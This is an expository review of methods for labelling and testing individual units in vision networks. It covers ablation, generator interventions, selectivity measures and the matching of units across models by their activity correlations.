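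Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can badly damage accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When they removed a bed-responsive unit from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. The small overall drop is expected, because with 365 classes of equal size, a loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

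Large losses like the bed unit's were common. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10%. The largest loss was 50%, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1%. Some of these losses must be due to chance, because the worst of 365 classes will show a drop even if the unit does nothing useful. Suppose removing a unit changes the outcome for 10 of the 200 test images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The worst class would typically lose about 5 points, so losses above 10 points are hard to explain by chance alone.

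Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units reduced accuracy on that class by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

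Zhou and colleagues confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, but showed that it does more damage to the worst-hit class. Removing a unit whose label had a higher IoU also tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, though the relationship was weaker than for class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such units contribute to many classes, which is plausible for a unit that detects trees. The total size of a unit's weights, which can be measured without knowing what the unit detects, predicted both kinds of damage. Important units can therefore be found without a good label, though one may help to explain why they are important.

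Some of the classes affected by removing a unit support its label. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls hurt recognition of waterfalls, fountains and hot springs most. Removing a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background hurt recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These classes share no object category, so the visual description explains the result much better than a label such as "ambulance" would. But "bed", "pillow" and "blanket" all predict worse recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels. To choose between these labels, one would have to write down which classes each predicts will be affected before removing the unit, and include some classes for which the predictions differ.

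### Switching units off and on in a generator

Interventions test a label more directly in an image generator, because one can see whether the named object disappears. In 2020, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in one layer of a church generator by their IoU with "tree" and switched off the top 20. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 generated pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood.

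The units were chosen by their overlap score rather than their effect, so this result is better evidence for the score than the ski-resort experiment was. However, it is still evidence about the 20 units as a group. Ten of them could account for most of the effect, and a unit near the bottom of the list might have a higher IoU with some other concept. The generator can also draw trees without the units that match "tree" best, since 47% of tree pixels remained.

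*GAN Dissection* compares this way of choosing units with one based on their effects. Bau and colleagues define the average causal effect of a set of units $U$ on a concept $c$ as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the picture with the units forced on, $x_a$ is the same picture with them forced to zero, and $s_c$ marks the pixels of the concept. They then search for a small set of units with a large effect, by giving each unit a weight between 0 and 1 and penalising large weights. Units chosen this way removed more trees than the same number of units with the highest IoU. Some advantage is to be expected, since the search optimises the very thing that the comparison measures. But it does mean that the units that overlap most with trees are not exactly the ones that do most to produce them.

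A segmentation model both supplied the labels and judged the result, as in the test of the kitchen generator's "window" unit, so its errors could affect both. Looking at the pictures partly guards against this, and the published examples do show trees vanishing.

Another experiment in *GAN Dissection* found that switching off 20 random units had little effect on realism, which makes it more likely that the loss of trees was specific to the units chosen. People spent about ten minutes picking out 20 units that were most active on visible flaws. Switching these off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is smaller for more realistic pictures, from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units gave 43.17. Human raters preferred the pictures with the flaw-related units off to the originals 72.4% of the time, and the pictures with random units off 49.9% of the time.

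Objects were easier to remove from some scenes than from others. In a conference-room generator, switching off 20 units chosen for their effect removed most people, curtains or windows, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms, and in some scenes similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced them. Bau and colleagues suspect that objects are hard to remove when the generator's training pictures always contain them, so an object that survives doesn't prove that the label is wrong. When a painting replaces a window, it suggests that other units had already placed a framed rectangle on the wall and that the "window" units determined only what kind it was.

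Switching units on gave equally uneven results. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues forced the 20 units that best matched "door" to a high value at one location in a picture of a church. If the location was on a building, a door often appeared, in a size and style that suited the building, and most easily where there was already a window. A door almost never appeared if the location was on a tree or in the sky. "Door" is a fair name for what these units contribute, but later layers can block their effect.

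Conversely, the kitchen generator often produced large windows while its "window" unit was inactive, so other units can evidently produce them too.

### Changing the picture

Mu and Andreas edited the network's input rather than the network itself. They looked for units that had a large connection weight to a scene class but a label that seemed out of place for it, then pasted content matching the label into a picture of another scene. In one case, pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor made the network classify it as a "clean room".

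One unit that contributes to the prediction "viaduct" has the label "washer OR laundromat OR viaduct". Mu and Andreas altered a picture of a forest path to trigger this unit. Three of the four networks they tested then predicted "viaduct", and the fourth predicted "laundromat". They altered another picture to target the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and two of the four networks changed their prediction from "street" to "fire escape".

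Tests that paste an object into an image are harder to pass than a vote by raters on a unit's top images, because the label has to predict something surprising about images that were not used to choose it. When a network mistakes laundry equipment for a viaduct, the error is good evidence that the unit's odd label picks up something real. But pasting in an object changes the activity of many units at once, so the changed prediction might have little to do with the labeled unit. One could check by pasting in the object while holding that unit at its original value; if the prediction still changed, the unit wasn't responsible.

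Mu and Andreas present selected examples and give no success rate, so it isn't clear how often a label leads to a working edit. They warn against treating such explanations as causal proof that a network encodes a concept, or a missing explanation as proof that it doesn't.

They also checked whether well-explained units go with correct predictions. In the scene classifier, the network tended to be more accurate on images that activated units whose formulas had a higher IoU (correlation 0.31). In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The units with the best-fitting labels in that model responded to shortcuts, such as the word "nobody", that often led to wrong answers, so a label can fit very well because the unit is doing something crude.

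### How well measures of selectivity agree

Gale and colleagues tested how well AlexNet's units pick out whole images of an object, using 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network had classified correctly. They used several measures:

- Precision is the share of the most activating images, usually the top 60, that belong to one class.
- Class selectivity is the measure that Morcos and colleagues used.
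- Recall at 95% precision is the share of a class's images that the unit can pick out if only 5% of its detections may be wrong.
- Maximum informedness is the share of the class that exceeds a threshold minus the share of other images that exceed it, at the best possible threshold.

Across units, the measures correlated weakly:

| | Class selectivity | Recall at 95% precision | Maximum informedness |
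|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Class selectivity | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Recall at 95% precision | | | 0.10 |

Even a correlation of 0.38 means one measure accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the other. A unit can therefore look highly selective by one measure and ordinary by another. For example, one unit had a class selectivity of 0.94 for a class that supplied only 11% of its top 100 images.

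Another unit shows why the choice matters. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 were of monarch butterflies, so judged by precision it is an excellent monarch detector. But those 59 are only 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarch images, and 72 others didn't activate the unit at all. At the threshold that gave the highest informedness (0.82), more than 99% of the images that passed were not of monarchs.

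That last figure makes the unit look worse than it is because only about one picture in 580 shows a monarch butterfly. With a class this rare, most detections can be wrong even if few other pictures exceed the threshold, as with the "buffet" unit. An informedness of 0.82 means that at most 18% of other images exceed it. The unit separates monarchs from most other images, but high activity doesn't reliably indicate one.

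Gale and colleagues applied the same reasoning to units that Network Dissection had labelled "bus". They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 300 of which belonged to one of three bus classes, and counted the buses among each unit's top 100 images:

| Network | Units labelled "bus" | Buses in the top 100, unit with highest IoU | Buses in the top 100, best unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, trained on scenes | 7 | 45 and 53 (two units tied) | 53 |
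| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 27 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 0 | 58 |

For 26 of the 49 units, fewer than ten of the top 100 images were of buses. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" had no bus images in its top 100. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the label to mean that an active unit indicates a bus.

The evidence better supports the weaker claim that these units respond to buses more than to most things. On average, all of them were more active on buses than on other images, often several times more, and the best had nearly 200 times as many buses in its top 100 images as expected by chance. The test also counts some correct responses as errors, because ImageNet gives each picture only one class and a picture containing a bus may be classed as a traffic light. Gale and colleagues accept that what counts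 as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and suggest that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with the object. That seems a better description than "bus" for many of the 49 units.

### Testing labels on generated images

Suitable test photographs don't exist for every label, but a text-to-image model can produce pictures for most of them. *CoSy* uses such a model to generate a set of images from the label, 50 in the main experiments. It records the unit's average activation on each of these images and on ordinary control photographs, then scores the label by how far the two groups differ. One score is the AUC between the generated and control images. The other is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, divided by the standard deviation on the control images.

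The researchers first checked the procedure on output units, whose correct labels are known. For four ImageNet networks, the correct label had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels. The networks also responded similarly to generated and real pictures of the same class, though activations were slightly higher for the generated ones.

For units inside the networks, the results varied greatly with the labelling method. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.96 for labels from INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN, which is no better than chance. The comparison favours INVERT because it also uses AUC to choose its labels. Scores for all methods tended to fall in lower layers.

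Network Dissection was not among the methods tested. The same test could score its labels, but it would work better for some than for others. A text-to-image model can draw a bus, but the researchers warn that it may struggle with an abstract label like "white objects", and such labels may explain part of MILAN's low score. Network Dissection's colour and texture labels would probably pose the same problem, and the texture labels most need checking.

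Oikarinen and colleagues object that using generated images favours unit labels that are too narrow. The procedure treats every control image as lacking the concept, although some contain it, so it needs a score that hardly changes when images are missing their concept labels. The AUC and the difference in means both hardly change in this case, so they fail the missing-labels test, which requires the score to change.

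Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and dogs make up 11.8% of the control images, as they do in ImageNet. Generated poodles would activate the unit more strongly than all the control images without dogs and half of those with dogs, for an AUC of 0.94. Generated dogs of all breeds would get the same score, so the test couldn't distinguish "poodle" from "dog". If the unit responded slightly more strongly to poodles, "poodle" would score higher than "dog", even though that label leaves out every other breed.

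Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining generated images with another source of evidence, such as human judgements of the images that activate a unit most. The two methods fail in opposite ways. For example, raters who see only the top images can't tell when a label is too broad. To test the "crosswalk" unit, one could generate images of crosswalks, blinds and staircases and compare the unit's activations. If it responded to all three, "horizontal lines" would be the better label, even if raters had approved "crosswalk".

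## What the same label in two models shows

In 2020, Bau and colleagues reported that an image classifier and an image generator both contain units that match "tree", although nobody had taught either network that concept. Two units can share a label but have little else in common, so the labels alone can't show that the two networks compute trees in the same way. Bau and colleagues don't claim that the networks do.

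### How much overlap a shared label guarantees

Suppose units A and B, in two different networks, both get the label L on the same probe images. IoU measures how similar two masks are, so 1 − IoU measures how far apart they are. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance from A to B can't be longer than the route through L:

$$1 - \mathrm{IoU}(A,B) \le \big(1 - \mathrm{IoU}(A,L)\big) + \big(1 - \mathrm{IoU}(B,L)\big)$$

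Rearranging gives the smallest IoU that the two units can have with each other:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) \ge \mathrm{IoU}(A,L) + \mathrm{IoU}(B,L) - 1$$

The right-hand side is positive only if the two scores add up to more than 1.

| IoU of each unit with the shared label | Guaranteed IoU between the units |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 |

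Typical labels have scores between 0.05 and 0.30. Even the table unit in *GAN Dissection*, which scores 0.34, is guaranteed to overlap with a table unit in another model only if that unit scores above 0.66.

Units from two networks can have the same label and the same IoU without ever being active in the same place. The "tree" unit from the first worked example has 200 active pixels, 100 of them on a concept of 1,000 pixels, so its IoU is 100/1,100, or 0.091. A unit from another network could have the same numbers but cover a different 100 tree pixels, perhaps because the first unit responds to conifers and the second to bare winter branches. The units' other active pixels could also fall in different places.

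The two units could equally well be identical, with an IoU of 1. The true overlap is probably somewhere in between. If each unit's 100 tree pixels were a random tenth of all the tree pixels, the two units would share about 10 of them, for an IoU of 10/390, or 0.026. Two unrelated masks of 200 pixels in a dataset of 40,000 pixels would share only one on average. The shared label is therefore evidence of some overlap, but in this case too little for either unit to pass the 0.04 cut-off as a detector of the other.

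The guarantee is slightly stronger when the concept is small. If two units each have 1,000 active pixels that include all 100 pixels of a concept, they must share those 100, even though each scores only 0.10. In general, two units must overlap inside the concept when their detection accuracies add up to more than 1. La Rosa and colleagues measured an average detection accuracy of 0.15, so this condition is seldom met.

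Real units with the same label differ. Zhou and colleagues observe that detectors of the same object category vary in visual appearance both within and between networks. The "bus" units that Gale and colleagues tested varied widely in how well they picked out buses.

Comparing two units by their top images can also be misleading. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) point out in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* that a concept in one model and its counterpart in another can have the same top images but unrelated activity on all other images.

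Even features trained to be shared across models can respond differently from one model to another. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a single set of features trained to reconstruct the activations of several vision models at once. One feature represents curves in all of them but responds more strongly to large curves in DINOv2 than in the others. Another is active on brown grass, but some of the images synthesised to activate it most also contain birds, which suggests that animals contribute to it too in the models those images were synthesised for.

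### Trees in a classifier and in a generator

The inequality compares masks on the same pixels, so it doesn't apply to Bau and colleagues' classifier and generator, whose units were labeled using different images. Even two perfect scores wouldn't show whether the units agree on any particular image. Running the classifier on the generated images would produce masks from both units for the same images.

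The two units also do different jobs, since a generator unit helps draw a tree rather than detect one. The labels are also distributed differently across layers. In the classifier, the last convolutional layer matches the most object classes, while in the kitchen generator, the fifth of 15 layers matches the most objects and parts.

A generator also needs more information about trees than a classifier does. Bau and colleagues note in *GAN Dissection* that a generator has to represent all the information needed to imitate its training pictures, which for trees includes leaf colour and branch shape. A scene classifier can ignore most of this if the presence of trees is enough to identify a park.

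*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states formally that if two models are similar with respect to a detailed task, they are also similar with respect to any coarser task derived from it, but that the reverse doesn't hold. Deciding whether each pixel is part of a tree is a coarse task, so two models that agree on it completely can still differ in everything the task doesn't require.

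Even a close match between two networks' internal activity wouldn't show that they compute the same function. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed two-layer linear networks mathematically and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can have similar representations without computing similar functions, and vice versa. However, networks that are robust to parameter noise have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. If training favours such networks, a resemblance between two of them is more informative about function than the general result suggests.

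Freiesleben objects that Network Dissection doesn't show whether a unit plays the role its label implies, and that one would have to remove the unit to find out. Bau and colleagues' removal experiments give the "tree" labels some support within each network. But the effects are too different to compare, because one network's generated pictures lost trees while the other network failed to recognise ski resorts.

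### What the shared tool contributes

Bau and colleagues used the same segmentation model and activation threshold for the classifier and the generator. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that labels can match across the two networks because of the shared method rather than any similarity between the networks.

The limited vocabulary is the most obvious reason that different units can get the same label. A unit for conifers and a unit for bare branches can both be labelled "tree" if the list has no narrower names. Some shared labels will also arise by chance. The two VGG16 networks that Chormai and colleagues labelled had 96 and 102 different concepts above the cut-off in their deepest convolutional layer. If each network had drawn its concepts at random from Broden's 1,197, they would share about eight. If only 200 concepts were common and large enough to be used as labels,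 random draws from those would share about 49.

The activation threshold narrows the choice of labels further, because it rules out very small and very large concepts in both networks. When both networks process the same probe images, the same concepts are common in both comparisons. Different images can still share a bias, since outdoor photographs and generated pictures of churches both contain many trees.

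Errors in the concept masks also affect the labels in both models. If the segmentation model marks hedges as trees, a hedge unit in the classifier and a hedge unit in the generator will both get the label "tree". If the errors were independent, the two units would probably get different wrong labels, and the mistake would be easier to notice.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of the agreement between two models' labels comes from the segmentation model. The closest evidence is the older bedroom generator in *GAN Dissection*, which had spurious "sky" units. A comparison with a scene classifier would have found "sky" units in both, but the generator's label would have been the segmentation model's error.

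The tool can also hide real agreement. A segmentation model probably segments photographs more accurately than generated pictures, so two units that respond to the same thing could get different labels. Overall, the tool could raise or lower the number of shared labels.

Chormai and colleagues found that the distributions of concepts in their two VGG16 networks generally agreed. But the networks had the same architecture and were both trained on ImageNet, so we would expect them to agree whether the labels reflected the networks or the labeling tool. Comparing networks that should differ gives more useful evidence.

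### The same computation with different labels

Networks with different labels don't necessarily compute different things, either. Bau and colleagues rotated the representation in AlexNet's conv5, which removed 80% of the unique detectors without destroying any information.

If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$ and $g$ is the rest of the network, the full network computes $g(f(x))$. The experiment replaced $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. A modified upper part, $g'(r) = g(Q^{T}r)$, undoes the rotation before it does anything else:

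$$g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The rotated network therefore gives exactly the same output as the original for every possible image, despite having far fewer unique detectors.

A layer with two units shows how the labels disappear. Suppose one unit has the value 10 on trees and 0 on sky, and the other has 0 on trees and 10 on sky. After a 45-degree rotation, the first new unit is the sum of the two old ones divided by √2. Its value is 7.1 on both trees and sky, so neither label fits it well. The second new unit is the difference between the old sky unit and the old tree unit (sky minus tree), divided by √2. Its value is 7.1 on sky and −7.1 on trees. Neither new unit has the "tree" label, but the next layer can recover the old tree unit by subtracting the second new unit from the first and dividing the result by √2.

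The number of detectors fell steadily as Bau and colleagues applied larger fractions of the full rotation. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both. It dropped more in the Places365 network, which had more detectors before rotation.

Earlier researchers had concluded that random mixtures of units are as meaningful as single units. Zhou and colleagues' examples suggest why the findings differ. The top images for one mixture looked like a consistent set of heads, and only the IoU over the whole dataset revealed its poorer match.

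However, the effect of rotation depends on the architecture. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, rotated the units of three networks trained on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost labels, as AlexNet had. Rotation did not reduce the number of labelled units in a ResNet-50 without the usual ReLU at the end of each block, and it increased the number in a ConvNeXt, which also lacks an activation function there.

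Their explanation is that ReLU makes individual units special by setting each unit's negative values to zero separately. A network can reorder its units or multiply them by positive numbers before the ReLU and undo this afterwards. After a general rotation, no linear correction works for every input. Without a ReLU, there is no reason for a concept to correspond to one unit rather than a mixture of units.

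The two networks without the final ReLU also had far fewer labelled units to begin with. The ConvNeXt may still have learned as many concepts as an ordinary ResNet-50 but stored them in mixtures of units that a unit-by-unit method doesn't find, so comparing label counts could understate how many it learned. This may also be why the ConvNeXt labels in Yan and colleagues' bootstrap were so unstable, although neither paper tests this explanation.

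When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, to AlexNet, accuracy went from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concept detectors fell considerably. They suspect that the technique lets the network rotate its units during training. Whether or not they are right, a missing "tree" unit is poor evidence that a network has no information about trees.

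### Labels that change with training

Zhou and colleagues compared many networks on the same Broden images, with the same vocabulary and thresholds, and found large differences in their labels. This suggests that the labels depend on the network as well as the tool.

The clearest case is a network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures. It never sees colour during training, and almost none of its units were labelled with a colour. A tool that assigned labels by how common each concept is would have given this network as many colour labels as any other. The test is weaker than it sounds, though, because colour units are rare in this layer anyway. In the rater study, only 12 of the 194 interpretable conv5 units were colour units.

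Other training tasks also affected which concepts the units detected. Zhou and colleagues tested twelve self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs. These networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. The ones trained on puzzles or on predicting a video's sound had some units for objects and parts, which would be useful for those tasks. A ResNet18 trained to help write captions had many object detectors.

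Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's single objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of several objects. The probe images may also have contributed. Nearly a third of Broden's images are scenes from ADE20K, and Ramaswamy and colleagues found that labels depend heavily on the choice of probe images. The difference would be more convincing if it also appeared with probe images closer to ImageNet's.

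Differences between architectures are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues ranked them by number of unique detectors, with ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But ResNet also has many more units in its last convolutional layer, and they acknowledged that the count may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first. When they tripled AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, they found many more unique detectors, although accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Increasing the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more detectors.

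The evidence from generators is weaker, because the images change along with the network. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found units for stoves and cabinets in a kitchen generator and units for seats in a conference-room generator. The labels would differ in this way even if they reflected only the images, since a unit can't be labeled with a concept that never appears in the generated images.

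They also found that one improvement to a generator's training increased the variety of concepts among its units by more than 40%. The improved generator produced more realistic pictures, which a segmentation model can presumably segment more accurately. Some of the increase may therefore come from better masks rather than better units.

Zhou and colleagues also found that networks with more unique object detectors tended to do better when their activations served as input for new classification tasks. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two clusters, and the supervised ones have both more detectors and higher accuracy. Much of the correlation could come from this difference between the two groups.

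### Restarts and fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues trained the same AlexNet three more times from different random starting weights. All three versions reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors and of unique detectors. A difference in these counts between, for example, a scene network and a colourising network is therefore unlikely to be due to the starting weights.

Similar counts of unique detectors are weak evidence that the networks learned the same concepts. Two networks could each have 60 unique detectors but only 30 concepts in common. The similarity could also come partly from the labeling tool, which was the same each time. To show that the networks learned the same concepts, Zhou and colleagues would need to report which concepts the networks had in common and how many they would share by chance.

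Fine-tuning continues training a trained network on a new task, so each unit's label can be compared before and after. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an AlexNet from ImageNet to Places365, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept the same concept, and 135 did in the opposite direction. Both counts are far above chance. If 50 equally common labels were shuffled among the units, only about five units would keep theirs.

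These figures are good evidence that a label depends on the unit and not only on the tool, because every unit was labeled by the same procedure with the same images. They are weaker evidence about two networks trained separately. A fine-tuned network starts as a copy of the original, so a unit may keep its label because its weights changed little. Godfrey and colleagues report that the units of separately trained networks are not just reordered copies of each other.

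The number of unique object detectors also changed in the expected direction. It fell at first and then kept rising in the network switched from ImageNet to scenes, while it slowly declined in the network switched from scenes to ImageNet. Architecture, layer width and probe images stayed the same, so the new training data must have caused the change.

Labels also appear gradually when a network learns from scratch. Detectors for objects and parts began to emerge in AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps, out of 300,000 in the standard run. Two units matched roads at first, and later one matched cars and the other airplanes. Together with the results from the colourising network, this is enough to reject the idea that the labels are purely an artefact, but it doesn't show how many of the labels shared by two particular models would have been there anyway.

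### Controls for a claim about shared labels

Applying the labeling procedure to an untrained network shows how many labels it assigns when the units have learned nothing. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) made a similar comparison for units in an image classifier that, in earlier work, had seemed to respond to the number of objects in a picture. The same statistical test picked out 9.6% of the units in the trained network and 12.8% in a network with random weights, so training can't explain the result. The outcome also depended on how many images the test used.

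Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among their test networks, but their text doesn't discuss its labels. La Rosa and colleagues found that the labels in untrained networks were mostly unions of colours, which suggests that two networks are less likely to share the label "tree" by accident than the label "grey". Khakzar and colleagues compared their chest X-ray networks with the same networks before training and found more detectors afterwards. But the initial networks had apparently already learned from ImageNet or other X-rays, so the comparison doesn't show how many labels a random network would get.

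An untrained generator is a poor control because its pictures would look like noise, and the segmentation model's masks would be meaningless. Rotation works better because rotating one layer and undoing the rotation in the next leaves every generated picture unchanged. If the rotated generator still shared as many labels with the classifier as the original did, the sharing would have little to do with individual units. Godfrey and colleagues' results show that this control is informative only for layers where rotation could be expected to reduce the number of labels.

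A claim about shared labels also needs a chance rate based on how often each label occurs. Suppose that 1% of the units in rotated networks get the label "tree". If labels were independent, the chance that a layer of 512 units has at least one tree unit would be

$$1 - 0.99^{512} = 0.994$$

Two such layers would both have a "tree" unit about 99% of the time, so finding one in each would mean almost nothing. For a label that only 0.1% of units get, one layer would have a unit with that label 40% of the time, and both layers would 16% of the time. Sharing many rare labels is therefore much better evidence than sharing "tree", "sky" and "building".

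Several papers propose checks for whether a single label could be due to chance. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* notes that small positive IoUs may be random, and tests whether images with the concept activate the unit differently from images without it. But with thousands of images, even a tiny difference passes such a test. La Rosa and colleagues suggest a modified IoU that penalises the overlap expected from random activation. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which studies models of tabular data, computes p-values under the assumption that no neuron prefers any concept. These methods can remove labels that arise from noise, but not the bias that two models share.

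Repeating the comparison with a second tool would address that bias. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) does this for language models by having two AI models write the labels, to confirm that the results don't depend on one of them. For vision networks, the second tool could be a segmentation model with different training data and a different vocabulary, or a method that uses no masks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses a method of the second kind, which labels units by comparing them with text and then compares the share of units in each category across models. If the second tool also labels both units "tree", shared mask errors become a less likely explanation for the match.

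The most direct check is to compare the units with each other. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a study of language models, argues that claims about a shared mechanism should rest on overlap between sets of neurons. A classifier trained on one dataset's activations that also works on another's is not enough evidence, because different neurons can carry the same information.

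*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses a design that vision researchers could adapt. It selects neurons for each label, once from audio and once from text, and measures how much the two sets overlap. It then tests whether sets with matching labels overlap more than sets with different labels, by comparing the gap with the gaps from every possible reordering of the labels. Five emotions can be ordered in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120. With two genders it is 1/2, so the test cannot give a significant result.

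In vision, one would show both networks the same images and compute the IoU between activation masks, for pairs of units with the same label and for pairs with different labels. This test is easy to pass, because a tree unit and a sky unit will hardly overlap if each responds mostly to what its label names. Two tree units would pass even if they responded to unrelated trees. A stricter test would require the two tree units to overlap more than two units that each activate on random tree pixels. In the earlier example, where two 200-pixel masks each have 100 pixels on trees, the masks would have to share clearly more than 10 pixels.

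## Matching units across models by their activity

Researchers can compare two units without naming either of them. They show both networks the same images, resize the two activation maps to the same grid, and calculate how closely the values rise and fall together. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

$$r_{A,B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,p} \frac{A(x,p)-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}\cdot\frac{B(x,p)-\mu_B}{\sigma_B}$$

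Here $A(x,p)$ is the activation of unit A at position $p$ of image $x$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation, and $N$ is the total number of positions across all images. A correlation of 1 means the two units always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The method uses no concept vocabulary, concept masks or activation threshold, so errors in those can't affect it.

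### Networks with different starting weights

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random starting weights, and all reached about 58.7% accuracy. The researchers then correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another, using ImageNet's validation images. Correlation suits this comparison because it ignores the scale of activations, which can differ between similar units. A unit for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27.

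Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Many-to-one matching gives each unit its most correlated counterpart, even if another unit already has it. One-to-one matching uses each counterpart only once and maximizes the total correlation. Both methods usually gave well-matched units the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same thing. If one network has six units for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated unit.

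Many units had no close counterpart at all:

| Layer | Units with a counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 83% |
| conv2 | 63% |
| conv3 | 37% |
| conv4 | 8% |
| conv5 | 25% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since one unit then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. Three quarters of the units in conv5 still fell short of it, even though the networks had the same architecture, training images and accuracy. The similar numbers of unique detectors in Zhou and colleagues' retrained AlexNets are evidently compatible with most units having no one-to-one counterpart in the other networks.

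A unit without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network spreads over several units. Li and colleagues tested this by predicting each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Good predictions took an average of 4.7 units in conv1 and 2.5 in conv2. In conv3 to conv5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty. The researchers couldn't tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the fitting had failed.

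### Matching a generator with other models

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used an image generator's own pictures because the generator can't take photographs as input. The paper recorded the generator's activation maps during the generation of a picture, then fed that picture to another network.

They studied three generators (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five networks that take images as input. One of the five had learned from class labels and one, CLIP, from captions. The other three had learned without labels: two used DINO, which trains a network to treat different views of a picture alike, and one used MAE, which trains it to fill in hidden patches. The matching works like this:

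1. The generator draws 1,600 pictures, and a program records the activation maps of its units and of the other network's units, in all layers.
2. Bilinear interpolation enlarges the smaller map in each pair to the size of the larger one.
3. The program correlates every generator unit with every unit of the other network, over all pictures and positions.
4. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five most correlated units. This is the mutual nearest-neighbour rule.
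5. It repeats the search for each of the other networks and keeps the generator units that have a partner in all of them.
6. It groups generator units that closely resemble one another, so that several units for "face" count as one concept.

Although the networks had thousands of units, typically only about 50 shared concepts emerged for a given dataset and set of models. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish and the angler's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone.

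The matching did not use concept labels. The researchers described the highlighted regions afterwards. ImageNet's class names determined which pictures some of the generators produced, but the matching program was given no description of what the pictures contained. One concept highlighted a red hat, so the researchers checked what it responded to by generating new pictures that reproduced its activation map. These pictures showed that the concept was the colour red rather than hats.

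### Editing pictures through matched units

The researchers also used the matches to edit pictures. To remove an object, they set the activation maps of one or two generator units to their minimum, then searched for new input numbers that would produce the edited maps. This removed beer from a glass and food from a plate. Raising the activation of another unit added a tongue to a dog. They had tried overwriting the units directly, as Bau and colleagues did in their removal experiments, but this left visible flaws in pictures from large, varied generators.

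These edits involve only the generator. They support the claim that its units are tied to beer or tongues, but they don't show that the matched unit in a classifier has the same function. The search also changes the input, which changes the activity of many other units. The published edits are selected examples, with no success rate reported.

Another test uses both models. The researchers passed a photograph of a dog through a network such as DINO, then searched for a cat picture for which the generator's matched units had the same activation maps as the network's. The resulting cats had the dog's pose, so the matched units must respond at similar enough locations to transfer pose between the models.

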